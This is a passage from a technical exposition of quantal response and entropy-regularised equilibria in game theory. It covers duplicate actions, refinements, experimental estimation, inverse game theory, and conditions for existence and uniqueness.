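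Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes neither kind of equilibrium, which is mathematically convenient but not always psychologically plausible. Goeree and colleagues remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They offer an alternative, a power-law version of Luce's ratio rule, in which each action's probability is proportional to its payoff raised to the power 1/τ. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves these probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant can change them, as in Luce's original rule.

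No regular response function is invariant both to adding a constant to every payoff and to multiplying every payoff by a positive number. With two actions, if adding a constant has no effect, the choice probabilities depend only on the payoff gap. If rescaling also has no effect, the probabilities must be the same for every positive gap, however small. By continuity, they must also be the same at a gap of zero, so the player would not respond to payoffs at all.

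### Duplicate actions

A QRE also depends on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose that the row player has two coins that are identical in every respect and can show heads with either, so that the list of actions is H₁, H₂ and T. At a Nash equilibrium the total probability of heads is still 1/3, divided between the two coins in any way. Softmax gives each copy its own weight exp(v(H)/τ), so the total probability of heads becomes

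p = σ((6q − 2)/τ + log 2).

The extra copy works like a bonus of τ log 2 for playing heads. At τ = 1, p rises from 0.466 to 0.528, and the column player responds by lowering q from 0.311 to 0.237. With a thousand copies, p would be 0.993, and the row player could gain about 1.9 by switching to tails.

This happens because, in the random-shock interpretation, each copy draws its own shock, so heads gets two chances at a high draw and tails gets one. If the two copies are identical, there is no reason for their shocks to be independent. The same problem arises in economists' models of commuting, where painting half the buses a different colour makes the logit formula predict more bus passengers.

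The order of decisions matters too. If the row player first chooses between heads and tails, and then chooses which coin to use for heads, softmax at the first decision compares the same two payoffs as before, and p returns to 0.466, even though the options and outcomes are the same as in the three-action list. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) applies quantal responses separately at each decision point and reports that the resulting predictions systematically contradict the principle that inessential changes to a game's description should not matter.

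A suitable reference policy ρ can remove the problem of duplicated actions. If ρ gives 1/4 to each copy of heads and 1/2 to tails, the two copies together count as much as the original action, and p is again 0.466. An entropy bonus uses a uniform ρ, which gives every listed action the same weight in advance. That may be harmless for the two sides of a coin, but in a poker model with one way to fold and twenty nearly identical bet sizes, it favours betting simply because more bets are listed. A better reference would first divide the probability between folding and betting, then divide the betting share among the bet sizes.

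The choice of reference ρ also affects how much a player can gain by switching actions. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the same argument used for the entropy bound shows that switching to action a gains at most τ log(1/ρ(a)). For a uniform reference, the bound is τ log n. If ρ gives the best action a probability of one in a million, the bound is 13.8τ, and if ρ excludes that action, there is no bound at any temperature.

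### Why it is not a refinement

A QRE is usually not a Nash equilibrium. The exact formula gives a gain of zero only if all of a player's actions are equally likely, so a QRE is a Nash equilibrium only when every player plays uniformly. This happens in ordinary matching pennies but not in the running example. QRE is therefore not one of the refinements that game theorists have proposed to discard implausible Nash equilibria when a game has several.

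If a sequence of QREs converges as τ falls to zero, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. At each QRE, a player can gain at most τ log n by deviating, and this bound shrinks to zero with τ. Since expected payoffs are continuous in the strategies, nobody can gain by deviating at the limit either. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that these limits form only a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in almost every game the logit model selects a single one. Algorithms that follow the QREs as τ falls start from this selection result.

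Limits of QREs exclude some implausible Nash equilibria. *Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2018) discusses a game in which each player earns 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second action is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. But the first action is never worse than the second, so softmax always gives it a probability of at least 1/2, and no sequence of QREs can approach the second-action equilibrium.

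In that game the second action is weakly dominated, which means it is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. The best-known refinements rule out weakly dominated actions by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium (1975) is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of strategy profiles in which players give every action positive probability, but give an action more than ε only if it is a best response to the others' strategies, mistakes included. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds that an action that earns less than another has at most ε times the other's probability. Both definitions require the probability of a mistake to go to zero, however little the mistake reduces the player's payoff.

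Under softmax, the probability of a mistake depends on the expected loss from it relative to τ. If the loss shrinks faster than τ, the mistake never disappears. This happens in a variant of another of Velez and Brown's games. Player 2's action b₁ always earns 1 more than b₂. Player 1's actions a₁ and a₂ earn the same against b₁, but a₁ earns 1 more against b₂, so a₂ is weakly dominated. Any chance of b₂ makes a₁ the only best response, so the only perfect or proper equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). Under softmax, player 2 chooses b₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), which is also player 1's expected loss from choosing a₂. At τ = 1, the loss is 0.269 and player 1 chooses a₂ 43.3% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the loss is only 0.000045 and player 1 chooses a₂ 49.99% of the time. Lowering τ makes player 1's mistake more common because player 2 chooses b₂ so rarely that the loss from a₂ becomes tiny even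 relative to τ. As τ approaches zero, the probability that player 1 chooses the weakly dominated action approaches one half.

Softmax exploration and proper equilibrium both make worse mistakes rarer, which is why Garrido-Merchán associates them. But proper equilibrium also requires the probability of a worse mistake, divided by that of a lesser one, to go to zero. In this example, that ratio goes to one.

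The limiting equilibria depend on which part of a player's strategy the entropy cost applies to. Stahl applied it only to the player's errors, not to the intended strategy, and let the weight on those errors go to zero. The limits are then always trembling-hand perfect, though not always proper. But when the control costs apply to the whole strategy, as in van Damme's model, the limits can include weakly dominated actions, according to Velez and Brown.

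Whether keeping weakly dominated actions is a fault depends on the purpose. Velez and Brown regard it as an advantage, since people in experiments persistently choose them. They call a Nash equilibrium "empirical" if it is the limit of behaviour in which a player chooses one action more often than another only when the first earns more. They prove that empirical equilibria are exactly the limits of regular quantal response equilibria as the players become perfect maximisers.

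This class is wider than the limits of softmax. In one of Velez and Brown's games, the players are at an equilibrium (a₂, b₂) that gives each of them 0, while (a₁, b₁) would give each of them 1. However, if player 2 plays a third action, b₃, by mistake, a₁ gives player 1 c less than a₂ does. Player 1 therefore prefers a₁ to a₂ only if b₁ is more than c times as likely as b₃. Near (a₂, b₂), b₃ earns player 2 about 7 less than b₁, so softmax makes b₁ about exp(7/τ) times as likely as b₃. This ratio exceeds even c = 100,000 once τ is below about 0.6, so the limits of softmax exclude (a₂, b₂), as properness does. Velez and Brown reply that someone facing a loss of $100,000 might well avoid a₁. Their definition keeps (a₂, b₂) whenever the additional loss exceeds 1 for both players, because it requires b₃ to be less likely than b₁ but not by any particular factor.

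## Do people play regularised equilibria?

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way, since the experimenter sets the payoffs and counts the choices. Comparing the counts with a QRE requires a temperature τ, which McKelvey and Palfrey estimated by maximum likelihood. They computed the equilibrium at each value of λ = 1/τ, calculated the probability of the observed choices if everyone played that equilibrium, and kept the λ that made this probability highest. If every player makes the same number of choices, this is equivalent to minimising KL(observed‖predicted), summed over the players.

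### Estimates from matching pennies

One of their data sets came from an experiment by Jack Ochs, in which sixteen people played a lopsided matching pennies game against changing opponents. The row player earned 4 for Up and Left and 1 for Down and Right, and the column player earned 1 otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time and the column player chooses Left a fifth of the time.

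*Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) recomputed the estimates. In the table, each pair gives the probabilities of Up and Left, and λ is measured per 1982 US cent, the unit McKelvey and Palfrey used to make experiments comparable. The last two columns give each prediction's divergence from the observed play.

| Rounds | Observed | Nash | Logit QRE | λ | Divergence, Nash | Divergence, logit |
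|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.500, 0.200 | 0.616, 0.383 | 1.85 | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.500, 0.200 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 | 0.109 | 0.003 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.500, 0.200 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 | 0.054 | < 0.001 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.200 | ∞ | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Nash equilibrium is the logit model's limit as λ goes to infinity, so the best logit fit can never be worse than Nash. The size of the improvement therefore matters, and it is large in rounds 17 to 48. In rounds 1 to 16, the improvement comes entirely from the column players. For the row players, the Nash prediction of 0.5 is closer to the observed 0.527 than the logit prediction of 0.616 is.

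The estimate of λ falls slightly, then doubles, then becomes infinite. The infinite estimate is weak evidence that players stopped making mistakes. In every QRE of this game, the row player chooses Up at least half the time. If Up were less frequent, Left would give the column player a higher payoff than Right, so the column player would choose Left more than half the time. Up would then be the better action for the row player, and so would be chosen more than half the time, which is a contradiction. In the last four rounds, the row players chose Up only 45.5% of the time. No λ can reproduce that frequency, and the likelihood is highest at the Nash end of the QRE curve, where λ is infinite.

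A different estimator gives the opposite answer for the same rounds. It computes each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed frequencies, then finds the λ at which softmax responses to those fixed payoffs best match the choices. This avoids solving for an equilibrium, which is slow in large games. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, found that this estimator agrees closely with the original method in rounds 17 to 48 but estimates λ = 0, or uniform play, in the last four. In those four rounds, Left was the better action for the column players, but they chose it only 28.5% of the time.

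McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates also vary between games. Turocy quotes a λ of about 1.3 for a four-action zero-sum game and 0.25 for a five-action one, which correspond to temperatures of roughly 0.8 and 4 cents. The difference between winning and losing was 9.1 cents in the first game and 11.4 in the second, so stakes alone can't explain the fivefold difference in temperature.

### Shocks that can explain anything

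Those fits assume logit responses. Haile and colleagues proved that without such an assumption, a good fit in a single game is no evidence for quantal response equilibrium. In any finite normal-form game, every profile that gives each action positive probability is a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of mean-zero payoff shocks. This holds even if the shocks must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution.

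Suppose that in the running game the row player shows heads 90% of the time and the column player 10%. Tails then earns the row player 1.4 more than heads, so the row player usually chooses the worse action. A construction from Goeree and colleagues (2005) can still explain this. Let the shock to tails always be zero, and let the shock to heads be 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. Both shocks average zero, but heads has the higher total 90% of the time. For the column player, heads earns 3.4 less than tails. If the shock to heads is 4.5 with probability 0.1 and −0.5 otherwise, the column player chooses heads 10% of the time, and each player responds to the other as the definition requires.

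The proof works because the observed behaviour determines every player's expected payoffs. The analyst can therefore take that behaviour as the fixed point and design shocks for each player separately, as in a single-person decision with known payoffs. Requiring the shocks to have mean zero does not limit how often one exceeds another, since a rare large loss can balance a frequent small gain.

The version with identical distributions makes the shocks dependent instead. The shock to tails is uniform between 0 and 20. The shock to heads is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 20. Both shocks are then uniform over the same range, and subtracting 10 from each gives them a mean of zero. In 90% of draws, the shock to heads is still 2 larger than the shock to tails.

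### Restoring testable predictions

Goeree and colleagues replied by restricting the response function directly. Their regular quantal response equilibrium allows only the regular response functions behind the own-payoff effect, which are defined by interiority, continuity, responsiveness and monotonicity. Within a single game, most of the restriction comes from monotonicity, which makes better actions more likely than worse ones. In the running game, heads is the better action for the row player when q is above 1/3, and for the column player when p is below 1/3. A regular equilibrium must therefore have p of at least 1/2 with q between 1/3 and 1/2, or p between 1/3 and 1/2 with q at most 1/3. These two rectangles cover 5/36, or 14%, of all possible pairs, and they exclude the pair (0.9, 0.1). In a matching pennies game with a prize of 9, Goeree and colleagues found that the four properties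 allow one sixth of all outcomes.

Logit with a common temperature τ is much more restrictive because it allows only a curve through the rectangles. If each player has a separate temperature, logit can reach any point inside them. A good fit is therefore more informative when both players share one τ.

Independent and identically distributed shocks guarantee monotonicity. In a 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the objection irrelevant because virtually every application assumes such shocks. That defends the applications but not the general concept, and the assumption is not always plausible. Similar actions may well have similar shocks, as in the duplicate coins example, and larger payoffs may have larger shocks. Unequal variances can break monotonicity even in simple cases. If three actions earn 1, 2 and 3, and independent normal shocks have variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01, the worst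 action is chosen about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never.

Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while holding the distribution of shocks fixed. Suppose an experimenter changes the payoffs but not the list of actions. They then use the opponents' observed play to compute how much each action's expected payoff has changed, and rank the actions from the largest increase to the smallest. The combined probability of the top action, the top two, and so on must not fall. This test doesn't assume a particular formula for the shocks.

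The evidence is mixed on whether a single distribution can explain behaviour in several games. Haile and colleagues cite a study of the traveller's dilemma in which one distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. They also cite a study of auctions that rejected a fixed distribution, and a comparison of several games in which a fixed distribution performed poorly. Many applications estimate a new λ for each treatment, which makes the model easier to fit and harder to refute.

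### Risk aversion and mistaken beliefs

Some of the logit model's failures come from the assumed payoffs rather than the noise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fitted one temperature to three of Ochs's games and found that the model exaggerated the effect of a player's own payoffs. They then designed a game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one.

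| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Up (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

If players care only about expected money, the column player cannot choose Right less than half the time in any regular equilibrium. If they did, Down would pay the row player more than Up, so the row player would choose Up less than half the time. Right would then pay the column player more than Left, so the column player would choose Right more than half the time, contradicting the assumption. In the experiment, column players chose Right only 35% of the time, and Left was the more common choice in all six sessions.

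Replacing money x with the utility x^(1−r), where a larger r means more risk aversion, corrected the poor fit. The estimates of r were 0.44 in this game, 0.42 in Ochs's games and 0.43 in a third set of experiments. A separate estimate from the same subjects' choices between lotteries was 0.31, and the equilibrium computed from the lottery data was close to how they played the game. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the parameters came from a different task.

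QRE also assumes that players correctly anticipate how often others make mistakes. M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2021, relaxes this assumption. Players must choose better actions more often, but their beliefs about others may be wrong as long as they still rank their own actions correctly. In the running game, a row player who favours heads may believe that q is 0.9 when it is 0.4, since heads is the better action either way. The theory has no temperature to estimate and predicts a set of choices and beliefs instead of a single point. Goeree and Louis reported that it compared well with leading behavioural models in predicting both choices and stated beliefs.

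### Working back from play to payoffs

If players do follow a logit QRE, an analyst can reverse the calculation and infer payoffs from behaviour. Economists and computer scientists call this inverse game theory. Taking logs of the softmax formula gives

v(a) − v(b) = τ log(x(a)/x(b)),

so the relative frequency of two actions reveals the difference between their expected payoffs, divided by τ. Every action has positive probability, so the logarithm always exists. At a mixed Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the actions in use all earn the same, and their frequencies reveal nothing about the player's own payoffs.

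A zero-sum game with m and n actions gives only m + n − 2 such equations for mn payoffs, so recovering the payoffs requires further assumptions. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. The equations then take the form Xθ = τy, where y contains the log-ratios and X depends on the features and the players' strategies. They prove that, when τ is known, play determines θ uniquely if and only if the rank of X equals the number of weights. When this condition fails, they construct a set of weights consistent with the data.

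In the running game, let the payoff for matching on heads be α, and let the other three payoffs be −β, −β and β. The two equations are

αq + β(3q − 2) = τ log(p/(1 − p)) and

αp + β(3p − 2) = −τ log(q/(1 − q)).

Solving for the payoffs from the equilibrium probabilities at τ = 1, p = 0.466 and q = 0.311, gives α = 3 and β = 1, up to rounding. An analyst who wrongly assumed τ = 2 would get α = 6 and β = 2. Only the ratio of the payoffs can be recovered without knowing τ, because careful players with small stakes behave exactly like careless players with large ones.

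*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) resolves this by assuming that the size of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is known. The paper proves that play then determines both θ and τ if and only if X satisfies the same rank condition and the equilibrium is not uniform. Its method estimates θ/τ by least squares and uses the known size to separate the two. With N observed plays, the errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√N, provided that no action's probability is too close to zero. This condition matters because a small error in a rare action's frequency produces a large error in its logarithm.

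Virk and colleagues confirmed this rate in simulations. They also tested assumed sizes from a tenth to ten times the true size, in games with 20 actions per player and eight features. The estimated temperature changed in proportion to the assumed size, but the relative weights stayed accurate. These tests draw play from an exact QRE, so they check the estimator and not whether people play a QRE. If the shocks could have any distribution, Haile and colleagues' theorem implies that one could infer nothing about the payoffs from play in a single game.

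Ochs's data show how much the assumption matters with human players. An analyst who knew every payoff except the row player's prize of 4 could estimate the temperature from the column players' choices, then the prize from the row players' choices. The first three blocks of rounds give estimates of 1.8, 2.6 and 3.9 for the prize. In the last block, the column players chose their worse action more often than their better one, so no positive temperature fits their choices.

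## Why does an interior fixed point exist, and when is it unique?

An analyst who fits a temperature to data, or infers payoffs from play, assumes that the game has a QRE at each temperature τ. If there are several, the analyst must also decide which one the players are playing. Every finite game has at least one QRE at every positive temperature, but whether it has only one depends on the temperature and on how the players' incentives affect each other.

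### Existence

The proof requires the choice map Q to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in payoffs changes the chosen strategy only slightly. Suppose the payoff lists v₁, v₂, … converge to v, and let x_k = Q(v_k). The simplex is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of the x_k converges to a strategy x. Under v_k, each x_k earns at least as much regularised payoff as any other strategy y. Regularised payoff is continuous, so in the limit x earns at least as much as y under v. Since h is strictly convex, only Q(v) has this property, so x = Q(v). The same holds for every convergent subsequence, so Q(v_k) converges to Q(v).

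Each player's expected payoffs are also continuous in the others' strategies. The response map, which replaces every player's strategy by Q of that player's current payoffs, is therefore a continuous map from the set of profiles to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves some point where it is. The set of profiles is such a set, and the point that stays put is a regularised equilibrium. (Games that move between many states need a further step, because payoffs then depend on what happens later.)

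In the running game, we can use the intermediate value theorem instead of Brouwer's theorem. Given p, the column player responds with q = σ((2 − 6p)/τ), and the row player responds to that q with a new p. At τ = 1, this takes p = 0 to 0.964 and p = 1 to 0.131. The output starts above the input and ends below it, and it varies continuously, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. With ordinary best responses, the output is 1 whenever p is below 1/3 and 0 whenever p is above it, so it jumps past the point where it would equal the input.

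Kakutani's theorem, which Nash used, applies despite the jump at p = 1/3, because the column player's best responses there include every q from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees that a set-valued map has a fixed point if each set is non-empty and convex and the map's graph is closed. Best responses meet these conditions.

Brouwer's theorem can also prove Nash's result, but only with a map built for the purpose. In Nash's second proof, from 1951, each player raises the probability of every action that beats their current average payoff by the size of the difference, then rescales. *Nash and Walras equilibrium via Brouwer* (Geanakoplos, 2003) replaces optimisation with "satisficing improvement". In one map of this kind, each player maximises expected payoff minus the squared distance from their current strategy. If switching to some strategy y would gain the player g, moving a small fraction s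 of the way towards y gains sg and incurs a penalty proportional to s². For small enough s the gain exceeds the penalty, so the player stays at their current strategy only if it is a best response, and the fixed points are exact Nash equilibria. An entropy penalty, by contrast, pulls the player towards the uniform strategy whatever their current strategy is.

### Steep regularisers and the interior

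A steep regulariser keeps the equilibrium off the boundary of the simplex, which the existence proof alone does not guarantee. Suppose a strategy x gives some action probability zero, and the player moves a small fraction s of the way from x towards the uniform strategy. If the player's payoffs span a range R, the expected payoff falls by at most sR. Because the regulariser is steep, the penalty falls by more than any fixed multiple of s once s is small enough, so the move is worthwhile and x was not optimal. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm state the general result that a steep regulariser's choice map reaches every point of the interior and no point of the boundary.

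For entropy, the softmax formula gives an explicit floor. The numerator is at least exp(v_min/τ), where v_min is the lowest payoff, and each of the n terms in the denominator is at most exp(v_max/τ). Hence

x(a) ≥ exp(−R/τ)/n.

With a reference policy ρ, the same argument gives x(a) ≥ ρ(a) exp(−R/τ). In the running game R is 4, so this lower bound is 0.009 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and an action with that probability would almost never be played. The logarithmic barrier, another steep regulariser, has a much higher lower bound of τ/(R + nτ), which is 0.024 at τ = 0.1.

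The squared Euclidean norm is not steep. Its choice map is x(a) = max(0, v(a)/τ − θ), where θ makes the probabilities sum to one. At τ = 1, if three actions earn 1, 0.5 and 0, then θ is 0.25 and the player chooses them with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, but it can lie on the boundary. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so with this penalty at τ = 1 the players never cooperate, whereas at the QRE each cooperates 22.7% of the time.

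Mertikopoulos and Sandholm found the same difference in learning rules. With entropy regularisation, the probability of a dominated action shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero, while with a non-steep regulariser it reaches zero in finite time.

The restriction to interior fixed points also matters for learning rules, which can have other fixed points on the boundary. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) studies Q-learning dynamics, a version of the replicator dynamics with an entropy term. Under these dynamics, an action with probability zero keeps probability zero, so every pure profile is a fixed point, however bad it is for the players. The paper proves that when every player's temperature is positive, the interior fixed points are exactly the QREs and at least one exists. A player with a temperature of zero can end up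 on the boundary.

### Uniqueness in monotone games

Suppose that a game has two QREs, x and y. Write x_i for player i's strategy in x, and v_i(a; x) for the payoff of player i's action a when the others play x. Consider the sum

M(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_a (x_i(a) − y_i(a)) (v_i(a; x) − v_i(a; y)).

It is positive if, on balance, the actions that players use more in x than in y also earn more there.

At a QRE, each payoff equals τ log x_i(a) plus a constant that is the same for all of the player's actions. Substituting this into M, the constants drop out because the differences x_i(a) − y_i(a) add up to zero. What remains is

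M(x, y) = τ Σ_i [KL(x_i‖y_i) + KL(y_i‖x_i)].

The right-hand side is positive unless x and y are the same. A monotone game, meaning one in which M is never positive, can therefore have only one QRE at each temperature.

Two-player zero-sum games are monotone because M is always zero. In the running game, changing q by Δq raises the row player's gap between heads and tails by 6Δq, and changing p by Δp lowers the column player's gap by 6Δp, so M = 6ΔpΔq − 6ΔqΔp = 0.

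Optimisation researchers state the argument as a variational inequality, the condition that no feasible change in strategy goes in a direction that improves payoffs. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) shows that the entropy term makes a zero-sum game strongly monotone. This means that M, computed with the slopes of the regularised payoffs, is at most −μ times the squared distance between the profiles for some μ > 0. *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) proves that a strongly monotone continuous game has exactly one equilibrium.

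The original game may have a large set of Nash equilibria. If all its payoffs are zero, every profile is a Nash equilibrium, but the only QRE is uniform play. The difference matters more with many players. Leonardos and colleagues consider networks in which each player plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same strategy in all of them. Even when the payoffs in the whole network sum to zero, there can be a continuum of Nash equilibria that give the players different payoffs. They prove that the QRE is still unique at any positive temperatures. This also holds if the payoffs sum to zero only after each player's payoffs are multiplied by some positive weight.

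Without the pairwise structure, a zero-sum game can have several QREs. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The bystander has no decision to make, so the QREs stay the same, and if the original game had several, so does the new one.

### Uniqueness at high temperatures

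Outside monotone games, a high enough temperature still guarantees a single QRE, because the response map is then a contraction. This means that it multiplies the distance between any two profiles by at most a constant below one. The map would leave the distance between two distinct fixed points unchanged, so there can be only one.

Here, the distance between two strategies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. With two actions, such as heads and tails, this is the absolute difference in the probability of heads. The distance between two profiles is the largest distance between any player's strategies in the two profiles. Suppose the game has N players, each player's highest and lowest payoffs differ by at most R, and two profiles are a distance d apart.

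We first bound how much a player's expected payoffs can differ between the two profiles. Suppose the opponents switch from one profile to the other in turn. Each switch moves at most d of probability between that opponent's actions, so it changes the player's expected payoff from any action by at most Rd. With N − 1 opponents, the total change is at most D = (N − 1)Rd.

Next, see how far the softmax response can move. If payoffs change at rates w(a), the derivative of softmax is

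dx(a) = x(a)(w(a) − w̄)/τ,

where w̄ is the average rate, weighted by x. When the rates lie between −D and D, their average absolute deviation from w̄ is at most D. It is largest when the player splits all the probability evenly between an action whose payoff is rising at D and one whose payoff is falling at D. The absolute changes in the probabilities therefore add up to at most D/τ, and the distance between the two responses is at most D/(2τ). *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) uses the same bound on softmax to show that a large enough temperature makes the response map a contraction in games with a continuum of players.

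Putting the steps together, the responses are at most (N − 1)R/(2τ) times as far apart as the original profiles. The map is a contraction whenever

τ > (N − 1)R/2.

Above this temperature, applying the response map repeatedly also converges to the QRE from any starting point.

For the running game, the bound is τ > 2, although the QRE is unique at every positive τ. The contraction does fail at lower temperatures. At τ = 1, players who start at p = q = 1/2 and repeatedly switch to their softmax responses go to (0.731, 0.269), then (0.405, 0.084), then (0.183, 0.395), and never converge to the QRE of (0.466, 0.311). Uniqueness therefore does not guarantee that this simple procedure reaches the equilibrium.

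*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) proves that softmax changes by at most 1/τ times the change in payoffs, with both changes measured in Euclidean distance. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) halves this bound to 1/(2τ) and proves that no smaller constant works. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) uses the smaller constant to derive a uniqueness condition for games in which each player's payoffs are linear in the others' probabilities, as they are in all two-player games and in networks of them. A matrix W describes how all strategies affect all payoffs, ignoring any payoff change that is the same for all of a player's actions. The QRE is unique if τ is more than half the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a change in the players' strategies. In the running game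 this norm is 3, so Wang's condition is τ > 1.5.

### A coordination game

Both high-temperature bounds are exact in a game where each player earns 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. With N = 2 and R = 1, the first bound is τ > 1/2. W has norm 1, so Wang's condition is also τ > 1/2.

For each player, heads is ahead by twice the opponent's probability of heads minus 1, so a QRE satisfies

p = σ((2q − 1)/τ) and q = σ((2p − 1)/τ).

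If p were larger than q, the second equation would give the column player a stronger reason to play heads than the first gives the row player, and q would be larger than p. The same contradiction arises if q is larger, so p = q. Setting m = 2p − 1 turns both equations into

m = tanh(m/(2τ)).

One solution is m = 0, where both players choose at random. The right-hand side is a curve with slope 1/(2τ) at zero, and it flattens as m moves away from zero. If τ ≥ 1/2, the slope at zero is at most 1, so the curve meets the line y = m only there and the random equilibrium is the only one. If τ < 1/2, the curve is steeper than the line at zero and crosses it once more on each side, which gives two more equilibria.

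| τ | Equilibrium probabilities of heads |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.237, 0.5, 0.763 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 |
| 0.25 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 |

The new equilibria separate quickly, reaching about 0.38 and 0.62 at τ = 0.49. At τ = 0.25, each player's average payoff is 0.96 at either outer equilibrium but only 0.5 at the middle one. With three equilibria, the one a pair of learners reaches depends on where they start.

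In this game, M from the earlier identity is 4ΔpΔq, which is positive when both players move towards heads. Each player's move then strengthens the other's incentive to do the same, and only a strong enough entropy bonus can outweigh this.

A small asymmetry in the payoffs breaks the symmetric branching. If matching on heads pays 1.2 instead of 1, the payoff gap becomes 2.2q − 1. As τ falls, the original equilibrium moves smoothly towards heads. At about τ = 0.41, when this equilibrium has reached q = 0.93, a separate pair of equilibria appears near q = 0.25. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) studies such transitions in two-by-two games, where the number of QREs changes between one and three and a tiny change in temperature can make the players' behaviour jump.

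### Several QREs but one Nash equilibrium

Harris, McCallum and Harre (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, report several logit equilibria in games with a single Nash equilibrium, including the prisoner's dilemma. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, instead find one fixed point at every temperature in the prisoner's dilemma and up to three in coordination games, which seems to support the natural expectation that only games with several Nash equilibria have several QREs.

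The results are compatible because Gavin and colleagues study a single population, in which everyone faces the same mix of strategies, so the two players can't behave differently. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector earns 5 and the lone cooperator earns 0.9. Defecting pays 2 more against a cooperator, but only 0.1 more against a defector. At τ = 0.1, there is a symmetric QRE in which both players cooperate 7.8% of the time. In another QRE, one player cooperates 25.9% of the time and the other 0.3%. The first player loses little by cooperating because the opponent almost always defects, while the second would lose more because the opponent often cooperates. Swapping the two players gives a third QRE.

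These extra equilibria exist only between τ ≈ 0.034 and τ ≈ 0.27. As the temperature falls, the number of QREs therefore goes from one to three and back to one, a pattern that Harris and colleagues call a "pleated loop". Finding a single QRE at both a high and a low temperature doesn't prove that there is only one at the temperatures in between.

The table compares the two high-temperature bounds with the temperature above which the QRE is in fact unique.

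| Game | (N − 1)R/2 | Wang's bound | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Coordination, both matches pay 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coordination, heads pays 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Prisoner's dilemma above | 2.05 | 0.475 | 0.27 |

Wang's bound is at least as good in all four games, but it can be worse in games with more actions, because the spectral norm of a payoff matrix can grow with the matrix's size even if R stays the same.

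### Many players

A bound that grows with N requires more randomness as players join. Melo (2022), in *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria*, instead used variational inequalities to study uniqueness, and applied the results to network games. The analysis also covers shock distributions beyond logit, such as nested logit, in which similar actions can have correlated shocks. This approach works even when the original game is not monotone, as long as the penalty is curved strongly enough to make the regularised game monotone.

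*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition of this kind for networks in which every pair of neighbours plays the same two-player game. The QRE is unique if every player's temperature exceeds the product δρ(G). Here δ is the spectral norm of the sum of the two players' payoff matrices, with one transposed so that the entries for the same outcome line up. It is zero in a zero-sum game and large when neighbours want the same outcomes. The other factor, ρ(G), is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere.

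In a ring of a hundred players who each play the coordination game with their two neighbours, each player's payoffs span 2, so the general contraction bound is τ > 99. Leonte and colleagues' condition, with δ = 2 and ρ(G) = 2, is τ > 4 for any number of players. The true threshold for uniqueness is τ = 1, because having two neighbours doubles a player's payoff gap and the equation becomes m = tanh(m/τ).

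Wang's results account for the remaining factor of four. Wang proves that the curvature of entropy is at least 2 in every direction within the simplex, so the right-hand side of the identity for two QREs is at least 2τ times the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. The left-hand side is at most δρ(G)/2 times the same sum, so there cannot be two QREs if τ > δρ(G)/4. In the ring, this threshold is exactly 1.

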